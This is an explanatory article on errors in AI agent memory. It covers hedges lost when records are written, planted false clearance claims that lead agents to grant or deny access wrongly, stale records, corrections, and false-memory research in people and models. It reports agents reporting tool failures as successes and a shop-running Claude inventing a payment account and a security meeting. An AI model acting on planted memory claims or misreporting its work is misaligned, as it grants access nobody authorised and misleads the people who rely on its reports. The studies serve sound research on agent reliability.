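To check whether the results simply reflected a tendency to grant requests, Kwon made Alice a real admin and put a false claim in memory that she was only a viewer. All three models tested denied her legitimate requests every time the claim was stated without hedging. When the claim included "probably" or "rumor has it", Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 escalated her requests instead, while GPT-4o mini still denied them.

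When an agent approved spending from an overstated budget, citing a source for a figure stated as fact again made no difference to the rate of wrong approvals. Expressing doubt helped less in this test. Adding "probably" made no difference to GPT-4o mini or Qwen 2.5, but a note that nobody had reconciled the figure stopped nearly all wrong approvals.

Source and wording are harder to separate than Kwon's conclusion implies. "Rumor has it" describes a source, though a poor one, and it stopped four of the five models completely. Trusting a "system of record" is also reasonable for an agent that cannot detect the forgery. The safer conclusion is that naming an ordinary speaker rarely makes these models doubt a claim stated without hedging. Similarly, Zhan and colleagues found that adding sources to the text of records prevented few prohibited actions.

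Some expressions of doubt have little effect on models. With "Alice is reportedly an admin", four of the five models granted 81% of requests, the same as with the flat claim, and Llama 3.1 granted 68%. Kwon calls hearsay a blind spot, with average rates of 27% to 54% across three phrases, but much of that comes from "reportedly". Haiku 4.5's 27% average comes entirely from that word, because it granted 81% of requests with "reportedly" and none with the other two phrases. With "I heard", Sonnet 4.6 granted no requests, but the phrase had no effect on Llama 3.1.

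The models' stated reasons for granting requests also differed. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 never mentioned the doubt in the 19 grants Kwon examined from each model. Sonnet 4.6 noted in 18 of its 19 grants that nobody had verified the clearance. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, granted only 5% of requests across the three hearsay phrases, so the weakness may shrink as models improve. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini still granted 41%.

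### Warnings and second sources

An obvious fix is to keep the unhedged claim and attach a warning. Kwon tried a tag that marked the clearance as unverified, first on a false memory and then on a correct one. With the correct memory, the agent should decide as it normally would.

| Model | False memory: wrong grants without tag | False memory: wrong grants with tag | Correct memory: needless escalations with tag |
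|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The tag had no effect on the false memory in two models and little effect in a third. The two Claude models acted on the tag, but they also escalated many requests they should have decided themselves.

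Given a stronger warning not to trust the memory and to escalate any decision that depended on it, every model escalated every request, even when the memory was right. Wrong grants and correct decisions both fell to zero. The models were following the instruction literally, because the remembered clearance was their only information and so every decision depended on it.

Storing the original message verbatim, without a tag, prevented wrong grants only in Sonnet 4.6. The other four models made as many as they did with Mem0's records. Adding the tag brought the rate down to 6% or less in all of them except Qwen 2.5. The casual wording of the original seems to have made the tag more believable, but for most models the wording was not enough on its own.

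A second source worked much better. Kwon gave three models an authoritative staff directory that listed Alice as a viewer, while the memory listed her as an admin. The models made no wrong grants and no needless escalations, even when the memory carried no warning. But the directory was always right, and Kwon instructed the agent in the prompt to check it. An agent with such a directory hardly needs the memory, and the test doesn't show what happens when the second source is also out of date.

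In the supplier example, adding the purchasing manager's name to "Delivery is on Thursday" would probably not make the agent more careful. It would be more likely to help if the record said that the manager *thinks* the supplier moved the delivery but has not confirmed it. The agent should check the supplier's order confirmation before anyone books a crew.

### How common is the problem?

Kwon's percentages describe a fixed set of cases and do not estimate how often errors occur in use. One author constructed all the scenarios, and the models ran at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely output each time. A partial rerun with more random output gave the same broad pattern.

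Independent work has found similar errors in other tasks. Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari (2026), in *AgentMemGate*, studied cases where memory systems store plans as facts. For example, a user says they might move to Seattle, and the system records Seattle as their home. They ran Mem0 and Graphiti, Zep's open-source memory system, on 147 model-written conversations. Of the plans that never came true, Mem0 presented 35.2% as the user's current situation before the outcome was known, and Graphiti presented 27.3%. Mem0 still answered 78.9% of the final questions correctly, partly because users later said what had happened, so testing only at the end would miss much of the problem.

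The extractor's instructions strongly affected how often it stored a tentative plan as a current fact. Sharma and colleagues built two extractors on the same model, GPT-5.5. The one told to record stated values directly stored 87.5% of tentative plans as current facts. The one told to record plans as plans did so for only 2.5%, though it made more errors as the plans sounded more settled.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 unedited records from two memory-writing systems and found that about a fifth went beyond what the earlier conversation supported. In one record, a woman who aspired to found a sports academy was described as "actively building" it. They also followed records through repeated consolidation, and the share that had changed whether an event was planned, uncertain or real rose from 15.8% to 78.1% by the fourth round with one model and from 12.0%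 to 92.6% with another. The set of records also changed between rounds, so repetition may not explain the whole rise.

Business email gave a different result. In *FACTWASH*, a model wrote records from Enron's emails, and Kwon labelled 29 of them misleading. Only two of these had lost a hedge, a source or a similar qualification, while the other 27 contained invented or inferred claims. In conversations built to contain hearsay, 11 of 20 misleading records had lost a qualification. The exact shares are uncertain because Kwon was the only labeller and agreed with their own earlier labels 70% of the time. But lost qualifications are probably a large problem only where people pass on things they are unsure of.

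### Keeping the doubt in the record

Checking records with another model catches only some of these errors. In Liu and Zhao's tests, three models approved between 59% and 90% of the unsupported records, depending on the model and the evidence it saw. Claude Sonnet 5 caught half of 20 misleading records in Kwon's labelled set, and Haiku 4.5 caught 30%. They often passed a record because its core fact matched the source, even though the record omitted the source's uncertainty.

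Preserving the doubt when writing the memory is more effective. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon added an instruction to keep any hedge, attribution or sign that a claim was unverified. Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted normally on confident statements. The instruction does not stop an attacker, who can state a false claim without hedging.

The doubt can also be lost when notes are compressed later. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, had two Claude models compress eight notes into 25 or 12 words. Each test note gave its source and certainty either in brackets or in labelled fields, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 30.3% of notes with fields and 14.4% of those with brackets, while Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56.1% and 40.8%. A repeat on Haiku 4.5, with 60 new claims and a prediction published beforehand, found almost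 the same gap. Adding words without making the doubt clearer did not help. Even with fields, Haiku lost the doubt or the whole claim more than two-thirds of the time, so a better format cannot make up for a very tight word limit.

Sharma and colleagues instead hold each uncertain plan outside the main memory, then move it in if the user confirms it or delete it if the user drops it. With the direct extractor, this cut the share of unrealised plans stored as facts from 87.5% to zero and raised correct final answers from 65% to 95%. On a harder set of conversations, the system still stored 3.4% of unrealised plans as facts.

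The system did worse when users confirmed a plan only indirectly, for example by mentioning in passing something they had earlier planned to do. It answered 13 of 20 such questions correctly, while the version that stored every plan as fact answered 19 correctly, but only because these plans had come true.

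## Does correcting a fact correct what was built on it?

Some false records get past every precaution, and some true ones become false when the world changes, so both kinds need correcting. But people and agents draw conclusions from what they remember, and those conclusions can remain after the fact they were based on is corrected.

### The warehouse fire

In the *continued influence effect*, people keep reasoning from information after learning that it was wrong. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, this happens even when people remember the correction, and even when they have been warned that misinformation tends to persist.

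*Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) is the best-known demonstration. Participants read a series of short reports about a fire in a stationery warehouse. An early report said that the closet where the fire began held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Participants then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Johnson and Seifert's earlier conference paper, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), gives average counts per person for 81 students.

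| What the students read | Answers that fit the paint and gas | Direct mentions of the paint and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then the correction | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then the correction and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Evidence of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The correction alone made almost no difference, although 95% of the students in that group recalled it. Evidence of arson, such as petrol-soaked rags, reduced mistaken inferences to nearly the number made by students who had never read about the paint. But students given this evidence still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as the others, so the new explanation weakened the old one without removing it.

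Johnson and Seifert concluded that people hold on to a discredited cause because the story makes less sense without one. Another experiment, with 61 students, supports this. Students made 3.40 inferences about the paint and gas when the reports placed them in the closet and then corrected this, compared with 1.13 when the reports placed them in a shop across the street. Most students who read about the shop could recall what it sold, so having the information in memory was not enough to produce the effect.

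According to earlier theories, a corrected fact still influences people because they fail to correct the inferences they have already drawn from it. In the 1994 experiments, though, people who read the correction right after the original fact made as many mistaken inferences as people who read it later, when they had presumably already drawn more inferences from that fact. Some of the effect must therefore come from inferences that people make after the correction.

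Later reviews found that corrections help, but the false claim often keeps some influence. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a very small remaining effect, a correlation of 0.05. Corrections worked less well after a delay, or when people had heard the false claim several times or from a credible source.

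A 2023 meta-analysis of false beliefs about science found a more pessimistic result, that corrections failed on average. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, and Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average combined how far beliefs had moved with how far they still had to go. Simmons compared this to averaging the weight a dieter lost with the weight they failed to lose. In reply to Butler's team, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended their method on the ground that only 28% of the experiments measured both quantities. They put the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 standard deviations, so both sides agree that corrections work in part.

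Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) report in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* that it is fairly rare for a correction to strengthen the false belief. It is less clear how widely the continued influence effect applies. Much of the evidence comes from a few fictional stories, and *Did he or didn’t he?* describes mixed results for retracted claims about someone's character. This is possibly because such claims are often unconnected to what else people read about the person, whereas the paint explained the smoke, the fumes and the explosions.

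### How corrections fail in agents

An agent can fail to benefit from a correction because the correction never reaches its memory, because the old record competes with the new one, or because conclusions drawn from the old record remain.

An agent often receives no correction because nobody announces the change, as when Alice's promotion ended outside the recorded session. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a friend's number, finds the matching account on the payment service Venmo, sends money and stores the account for next time. If the friend's details then change, the agent uses the stored account without repeating the lookup and pays a stranger. Such a record is *stale*, meaning it was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that a stale record's link to its source can still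 be correct, because the link shows only where the memory came from, not whether newer information has replaced that source.

Past success can make this worse. *Experience Rot* (2026) reports that, in tests of six models, agents stopped checking a tool's results after using it successfully. When the tool then changed without notice, they reported failures as successes. When its documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents that had never used the tool.

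Even if the agent stores the correction, it may also keep the old record. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, increasing amounts of text from records that matched a question. Its accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the limit on this text rose from 64 to 512 tokens, although the newest statement was always included. An outdated statement could do more harm than an unrelated one of the same length. This is the agent failure that most resembles the continued influence effect, because the model is given the correction and still uses the old information. In *When Does Memory Help?*, agents that retrieved both an old and a new value sometimes averaged them, asked the user or picked the old one. The records had no dates or sources to help them choose.

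Software can often make this choice without a model. *StaleBench* (2026) reports that a simple model-free filter improved two releases of a memory system by 18.0 and 36.7 percentage points.

### Retiring old records

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent with outdated records can do worse than one with no memory. In each run, an agent chose a tool for each of 160 tasks. Its memory held the tools that had worked before on the same kind of task. During the run, a hidden rule changed which tool was correct, while the tasks looked much the same. The table shows average success over 50 runs in the phase when the rule was fully reversed.

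| Memory system | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| No memory | 31% |
| Append-only: keeps every record in use | 21% |
| Last write wins: a new success replaces the old record | 21% |
| Reactive forgetting: clears the memory after failures | 80% |
| Reset by a program that knows when the rule changes | 81% |
| TEPA: retires records that new evidence contradicts | 95% |

Append-only memory had helped while the rule was stable, but after the reversal its success rate was about a third lower than with no memory. Last write wins did no better because, in this test, it replaced an old value only after the agent succeeded with a different tool. An agent that follows its old record seldom tries a different tool.

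TEPA gives each record a key, which identifies what the record is about, and a value, such as the tool to use. It counts later evidence that supports the value (s) and evidence that contradicts it (f), and estimates the chance that the record is still valid as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA retires a record when q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, because a record with ten past successes would need 25 failures before q fell that low. TEPA therefore also retires a record when its recent success rate falls below 34% after at least three outcomes. Retired records move to an archive, where people can inspect them but the agent's ordinary searches don't find them. Most of TEPA's remaining errors came just after the reversal, before enough contrary evidence had built up. When Zhou and colleagues switched off only retirement, success fell back to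 21%.

No language model took part in this test. A fixed program chose the tools, so the 21% shows what happens when an agent relies on its memory, but not how often a language model would do so. Zhou and colleagues also give a general condition for when memory does more harm than good. Let ξ be the probability that a search returns the outdated value, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit of whatever else the memory provides. Append-only memory is worse than none when

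ξη > b

For example, if searches return the old value 80% of the time and the agent follows it half of those times, the rest of the memory has to raise success by 40 percentage points to offset the resulting failures.

Other tests showed the limits of retirement. When a simulated user's preferences reversed, append-only memory scored 14%, no memory scored 84%, and a version of TEPA that tried out new records before using them scored 87%. Over the whole run, that version did no better than no memory, so retirement prevented harm here but didn't make the memory useful. In a test where a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, answered questions about facts that changed, append-only memory scored 58%, while TEPA and last write wins both scored 89%. If someone states the new fact outright, overwriting the old one works just as well. But TEPA scored only 4% on questions that required combining several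 facts. Retiring a record does not correct the conclusions an agent has drawn from it.

### One date, three conclusions

Suppose the supplier confirms delivery for Thursday 5 November, and the agent stores this. The agent also stores three conclusions it drew by combining that date with other records. The supplier then moves the delivery to Monday 9 November.

| Stored conclusion | What it rests on | After the change |
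|---|---|---|
| The unloading crew should come on Thursday | The delivery | False |
| Production can start on Friday | The delivery **and** a machine repair | False |
| The loading bay must be clear on Thursday | The delivery **or** a safety inspection that day | Still true |

If the agent corrects only the date, it keeps two false conclusions. If it deletes everything it derived from the date, it loses a true one, and someone may leave a truck in the bay during the inspection. It should instead work out each conclusion again from all the facts it depends on.

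Keeping every conclusion that still has one unchanged fact behind it can leave mistakes in place. This rule gives the right result for the loading bay, because the inspection alone is reason enough to clear it. But it also keeps the plan to start production, because the machine repair hasn't changed, even though the materials won't be there.

Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*. They define a *certificate* as a set of facts that guarantees a conclusion however the other facts change. The inspection alone is a certificate for clearing the loading bay, so the agent can link that conclusion only to the inspection, and the new delivery date won't trigger a recheck. Production needs both of its facts, so the agent must record both links. If the inspector later cancels, the link to the inspection prompts the agent to recheck the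 loading bay, and it finds that neither reason for clearing it still holds.

Linking a conclusion only to facts that could overturn it on their own would be unsafe. While the delivery and the inspection are both due on Thursday, either one is enough to require a clear bay, so the agent would link the conclusion to neither. It would then keep the conclusion even after both reasons were gone.

### Repairing the conclusions

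Chae and colleagues tested repair in 50 simulated supply-chain episodes. In each, an assistant received 24 facts, one per step, such as whether a port was open, and six of the facts were wrong. Twenty steps after each fact arrived, a program checked it and replaced it if it was wrong. In the meantime, a language model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or a DeepSeek model, answered yes-or-no questions by applying set rules to the facts. It stored its answers and used some of them to answer later questions.

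Outdated conclusions lowered accuracy even after the program had corrected the facts behind them. On 462 questions asked after a correction, accuracy was 90.7% with the outdated conclusion still in memory and 99.6% without it. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the drop came from the conclusion's content rather than the extra text.

The researchers also varied the delay before each check, from 2 steps to 20. As the delay grew, correcting only the fact did increasingly worse than repairing everything derived from it, because the model had more time to build on the error. At 20 steps, correcting only the fact left 0.22 more wrong answers per episode with GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.14 more with DeepSeek. These gaps come from 25 episodes and are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.40 for Luna. This failure fits the editing theory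 that Johnson and Seifert found insufficient for people, because the old inferences remain in the store as separate records and the agent can't locate them from the corrected fact.

A further experiment compared ways of repairing the conclusions while the episode was still running.

| Repair after a correction | Conclusions recomputed per episode | Wrong final answers per episode (Luna) | Wrong final answers per episode (DeepSeek) |
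|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the fact only | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Delete everything derived from it | 0 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Keep conclusions with one unchanged input | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Recompute everything derived from it | 10.8 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Recompute what a model had linked to it | 6.0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Recompute using the same number of random links | 6.6–6.7 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Deleting conclusions without recomputing them was worse than leaving them alone, probably because only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from a wrong fact had become false, so deletion mostly removed correct ones. This result loosely parallels the warehouse fire, where a correction worked best when it came with a replacement. Keeping any conclusion that had at least one unchanged input repaired nothing, because every conclusion drew on several inputs and a single correction always left at least one unchanged.

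For the selective method, Chae and colleagues had a model record which memories supported each conclusion when the assistant stored it. In longer chains of reasoning, following these links reached only about half of everything derived from a wrong fact, but 95% to 100% of the conclusions that needed repair. The model almost always included a certificate, which explains why such an incomplete record was enough. But the method did not save money here, because recording the links used about 100,000 tokens per episode with the DeepSeek model and saved only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of repair.

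An agent also has fewer correct conclusions to preserve when each one depends on a single chain of facts. In a public set of such questions, 94% to 100% of the stored intermediate answers that depended on a changed fact became wrong, so an agent had to repair nearly all of them. In one version, keeping outdated answers cut Luna's accuracy from 92% to 55% on the 38 questions they affected, and removing them fully restored it. Keeping stored answers did no harm on 24 other questions where they were still right.

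In the simulated episodes, the program always discovered the error on schedule, whereas an agent in real use would have to notice that a fact had changed. The model could also normally see every fact it needed. When searches missed a quarter of the required facts, even full repair left 1.76 wrong answers per episode with Luna and 1.48 with DeepSeek.

Even completely repairing an agent's memory doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If it booked the unloading crew before the supplier moved the delivery, the crew will still arrive on Thursday unless someone cancels. Ding and colleagues therefore ask whether a system can reverse the decisions that a record affected as well as the records derived from it. To do that, the agent needs a link from each conclusion to the actions based on it.

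## Do agents remember events that never happened?

Most of the errors described so far began with something real, such as a tentative remark repeated without its hedge or a date that later changed. But people can also remember words they were never shown and events that never happened. Psychologists have produced both kinds of false memory in healthy volunteers, and researchers have tested language models for false memories of words. Agents at work have also acted on invented events, some of which were already in their notes.

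### The missing word

In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of related words that left out an obvious related word, such as "sleep". Tested straight after each list, people recalled the missing word 40% of the time in the first experiment and 55% of the time with a larger set of lists. When later asked which words had been on the lists, they accepted the missing words about as often as the real ones. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 such lists and found that the strongest misled at least 60% of people, while others worked much less well.

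Psychologists have two main explanations for why people remember hearing "sleep" when it wasn't on the list. The related words may make people think of "sleep", and they later mistake having thought of it for having heard it, which is a failure of reality monitoring. Or people may remember the gist of the list but not the exact words, so a word that matches the gist seems familiar. In both cases, people make the error because they have no exact copy of the list to check.

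### Lost in the mall

Loftus and Pickrell (1995), in *The Formation of False Memories*, tried to create a false memory of a whole event. They gave 24 people short accounts of four childhood events, supposedly all from an older relative. Three were true, but the researchers had made up the fourth, in which the person got lost in a shopping mall at about age five, cried, and was rescued by an elderly woman. The relative had supplied details of the family's real shopping trips and confirmed that the person had not got lost in a mall at about that age.

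The participants wrote down what they remembered of each event and then discussed the events in two interviews over the next few weeks. Seven of them fully or partly "remembered" getting lost when they first wrote about it, and six did so in the interviews. They rated this memory as less clear than their real ones, at 2.8 out of 10 in the first interview and 3.6 in the second, compared with 6.3 for true events. When the researchers revealed that one event was false, 19 of the 24 participants correctly identified it. Loftus and Pickrell did not estimate how many people would form such a memory, and called their result only an "existence proof".

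In *Lost in the Mall Again* (2023), Murphy, Dawson and colleagues repeated the study in Ireland with 123 people, having published their plan beforehand. They left out another 63 people whose relatives thought they might really have got lost. The researchers judged that 15% of participants had a false memory at the start and 35% (43 people) had one by the second interview. Of those 43, 10 had a full false memory and 33 a partial one.

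By their own account, only 14% of the participants remembered getting lost, while another 52% believed it had happened but did not remember it. Under the researchers' rules, any element of memory, however minor, counted as a partial memory. The people applying these rules agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin rescored the 43 people's transcripts by counting how many of six core details of the story each person had recalled, and found an average below two. Twenty percent of those with supposedly full memories and 58% of those with partial memories did not recall being lost. About half described experiences that might have been real, such as getting lost somewhere else. Andrews and Brewin therefore suggested that the true rate could be as low as 4%, according to *Current state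 of ‘lost in the mall’*, a review of the dispute by Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025).

Loftus and others replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* that memory is reconstructive, so a false memory can be expected to include pieces of real experience. Murphy and a colleague objected to the choice of core details, such as the child's age, which none of the people with full memories had mentioned. Similar disputes surround other studies. A 2015 experiment reported that 70% of participants falsely remembered committing a crime as teenagers, but other researchers rescored it and found 26% to 30%.

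It seems that some people come to remember events that never happened, while many more come to believe the events happened without remembering them. People are also more likely to accept a false memory if the event is plausible. In one study of 20 people, included in the systematic review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, 15% accepted a false memory of getting lost in a mall and none accepted one of receiving an enema.

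Such errors are sometimes called confabulation, which means producing a false memory without intent to deceive. In medicine the word usually refers to a symptom of brain damage or of certain memory disorders. A patient may give a false account of yesterday without any prompting, and may act on it. The volunteers in these experiments were healthy and made their errors only after being given a misleading list or story. Writers on AI also use the word for false information that a language model makes up. A model can do this without intent to deceive, so the word fits in that respect, but it does not imply that the cause is the same as in a patient.

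### Word lists for language models

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1's memory of eight lists of 15 related words, each of which left out a word closely tied to the rest. The model recognised every studied word, but it also wrongly recognised 11.4% of the missing words, compared with 5.3% of other words that were not on the lists. Cao and colleagues describe this as similar to the human illusion, but the effect is far weaker than in people, who accept the missing words about as often as the studied ones. Two small open models, from Mistral and Meta, rejected every missing word.

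De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six open models on lists for which people wrongly recognise the missing word 70% of the time. The three larger models wrongly recognised at most about 1% of the missing words. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 wrongly recognised 20% of them but none of the unrelated words, a milder form of the human pattern. A small Qwen model wrongly recognised about a third of the missing words but did just as badly on unrelated words, so its errors were not specific to the illusion.

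These tests were easy in one respect, because the lists were still in the context window and the models could check each word against them. The lists are also famous, so a model might avoid the error by recognising the test. Claude Opus 5.5 could name the missing words when Zou tried the classic lists on it. Zou therefore built new lists from data on which words people associate, and presented them in ordinary conversation without announcing a test.

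Zou's agent never said that a word had been on a list when it had not. It took the test once on the evening of the conversation and again after the nightly rewrite, when it had only its written memory. According to Zou, this is because the agent cannot read back a word that was never written down. The agent's notes were evidently detailed, since it recalled at least 93% of a separate ordered list in every run that could be scored.

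Written notes can prevent this illusion only if they contain the actual words. If a model had summarized a list as "the user read out some words about bedtime", the agent would have only the gist, and it could make the same mistake because "sleep" would be a sensible guess.

A perfect score on word lists does not rule out other false memories. The same agent stored plausible wrong details as fact when Zou put them in its transcripts. Cao and colleagues also found a much larger error in GPT-4.1 when they tested its memory for pairs. They gave the model 980 statements that placed objects in locations, then asked about the original pairs and new combinations of the same objects and locations. For example, after reading that the lamp is in the cellar and the kettle is in the attic, a model might wrongly accept that the kettle is in the cellar.

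GPT-4.1 accepted 17% of the false combinations when each object and location appeared in only one pair, and 53% when each appeared in 20 pairs. It recognised at least 97% of the true pairs in both cases, so it had not lost the facts. It also accepted more false combinations as the test went on and the conversation grew longer, from 13% in the earliest questions to 65% in the last.

This is closer to the work of an agent that keeps hundreds of records about the same customers and suppliers. If the agent combines one customer's name with another's order, it remembers a purchase that never happened, even though the name and the order are both real. GPT-4.1 is an old model. Zou's agent answered at least 96% of questions correctly on a similar but smaller test, but that test was too easy to show whether newer models still have the problem.

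### How HaluMem tests memory systems

Word lists test a model's ability to recognise what it has read, but an agent's memory also depends on software that extracts and updates records. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, built a benchmark that checks these steps separately. It consists of long conversations between an assistant and 20 fictional users, which the researchers made in six stages:

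1. They created a profile for each user, with a background, current circumstances and preferences.
2. They planned how the user's career, health, relationships and tastes would change over the years.
3. They turned this plan into a dated sequence of events.
4. For each event, they wrote a summary of a conversation and a list of the facts that a memory system should record from it.
5. They generated the full conversations and added false remarks by the assistant, which the user never confirmed.
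6. They wrote questions and linked each answer to the facts that supported it.

The medium version has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user, and the long version adds unrelated questions and answers to reach about a million. Both contain 3,467 questions and 14,948 reference memories, 2,648 of which are false remarks. Human annotators checked more than half of the medium version's conversations and judged 95.7% of the facts and questions correct.

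Chen and colleagues score extraction in several ways. *Recall* is the share of reference facts that the system records correctly. *Accuracy* is the average score of everything it records, where a record gets 1 if it is right, 0.5 if it is partly right and 0 if it is wrong. *False memory resistance* concerns the assistant's false remarks:

resistance = false remarks left out of memory / all false remarks

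They tested six systems but could not score extraction for Zep because it has no way to list everything it stored from a conversation. Each cell below gives the figure for the medium version, then the long one.

| System | Recall | Accuracy | False memory resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43% / 3% | 61% / 46% | 57% / 88% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 43% / 2% | 62% / 41% | 56% / 88% |
| Memobase | 15% / 6% | 32% / 26% | 81% / 85% |
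| MemOS | 74% / 82% | 60% / 44% | 45% / 29% |
| Supermemory | 42% / 53% | 61% / 30% | 52% / 37% |

Records that matched a reference fact scored between 82% and 92% for accuracy. In the medium version, the remaining records averaged about 14% for both Mem0 and MemOS, so most of the inaccuracy came from material that was not on the list of facts to remember. The low accuracy figures therefore do not mean that systems got 40% or more of the users' facts wrong.

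The false memory resistance metric comes closest to measuring implanted memories. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the assistant says it remembers the user's friends Linda and Mark being supportive. The user thanks it and mentions Linda and Joseph, but the system stores the detail about Mark. As in the shopping mall study, the false detail comes from a source that claims to know about the person's past, and the person doesn't challenge it.

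High resistance can mean that a system stores very little. Mem0 kept only 12% of the false remarks in the long version, but also only 3% of the true facts. In the medium version, it kept 43% of each. Only MemOS kept a clearly larger share of the true facts (74%) than of the false remarks (55%). The comparison is rough, because a system gets credit for a true fact only if it records the fact correctly. But it suggests that most of these systems barely distinguished what the user said from what the assistant wrongly said about the user.

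Chen and colleagues tested updating on 3,122 facts that changed, classing each update as correct, wrong or missing. For question answering, each system retrieved records and GPT-4o used them to write an answer.

| System | Correct updates | Correct answers | Wrong or invented answers | Answers missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 26% / 1% | 53% / 28% | 19% / 17% | 28% / 55% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 25% / 1% | 55% / 32% | 19% / 22% | 26% / 46% |
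| Memobase | 5% / 4% | 35% / 34% | 30% / 29% | 35% / 37% |
| MemOS | 62% / 65% | 67% / 64% | 15% / 17% | 18% / 19% |
| Supermemory | 16% / 17% | 54% / 54% | 22% / 22% | 24% / 24% |
| Zep | 47% / 37% | 55% / 50% | 22% / 23% | 23% / 27% |

Nearly all the failed updates were omissions, and at most 1.2% were wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute the omissions mainly to extraction, since a system cannot update a fact it never recorded. They warn that the low rate of wrong updates is not evidence of reliability, because so few facts reached the update stage. Systems that recorded more of the facts tended to answer more questions correctly.

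The column of wrong or invented answers includes outdated ones, such as a user's previous job title, so it does not show how often systems made up an event. The systems did comparatively well on questions about things the user had never mentioned and on questions with a false premise. They did worse when they had to combine facts, follow changes or apply a preference to a new situation.

The scores are for 2025 versions of these products, and GPT-4o both wrote the answers and judged the results. Several of the researchers also built MemOS, which scored best on most measures but was the worst at resisting false remarks. Its resistance fell further in longer conversations.

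### Inventing an answer and storing an invention

An agent can invent an event while answering a question or while writing to its memory. An engineer can often tell when the invention happened by checking what the memory store contained before the question. If the event is already there, a model invented it earlier, and any later session that retrieves the record may repeat it. If nothing in the store or the conversation supports the event, the model made it up while answering. That answer can then become a memory if the system extracts facts from the assistant's messages, as the tested systems did with the false remarks in HaluMem.

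Anthropic's *Project Vend*, from June 2025, describes an agent that invented both a payment account and past events. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month, keeping notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. On 31 March it referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, the company that helped run the experiment, but nobody by that name worked there. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*.

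The next morning, the agent said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it could not, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never took place, in which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. The agent gave employees this explanation and returned to normal work. The meeting is a clear case of an invented event stored in memory, because the agent recorded it in its notes as well as telling people about it. Anthropic could not fully explain why the episode began or how the agent recovered.

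A game-playing agent spent much longer on a requirement that did not exist. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, also from 2025, describes runs in which the model played *Pokémon Blue*. In that game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants tea instead. Gemini repeatedly concluded that it needed the tea, which is not in the original game, and spent many hours looking for it.

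This error resembles the word-list illusion, because the model's general knowledge supplied an item that fitted the situation but was not there. The written memory did not prevent the error, and could make such errors last. Google's report calls it "context poisoning" when false information about the game gets into the agent's goals and summaries. The agent can then pursue an impossible goal for a long time, because it starts each step from text that presents the goal as real.

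For a second run, the developer told the model to disregard what it knew about the game. This prevented several of the earlier inventions. But most agents need their general knowledge to do their work, so it is more practical to check a remembered item or event against something outside the notes, such as the game's inventory or the office calendar.

Invented details in an agent's memory can be much harder to notice than a meeting that never took place. In 2026, Liu and Zhao found a record of a woman "actively building" a sports academy. Her ambition to build one came from the conversation, and only the claim that she was already doing so was invented.

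## Should an agent keep the raw record or a summary?

Liu and Zhao could identify the invented part of the sports academy record because they still had the conversation it came from. Keeping every conversation would guard against many of the errors described so far. People manage without such a log, and psychologists have explained how rebuilding a memory can make it more accurate. Their explanations only partly apply to agents because agents, unlike people, can store exact text.

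### When a guess improves a memory

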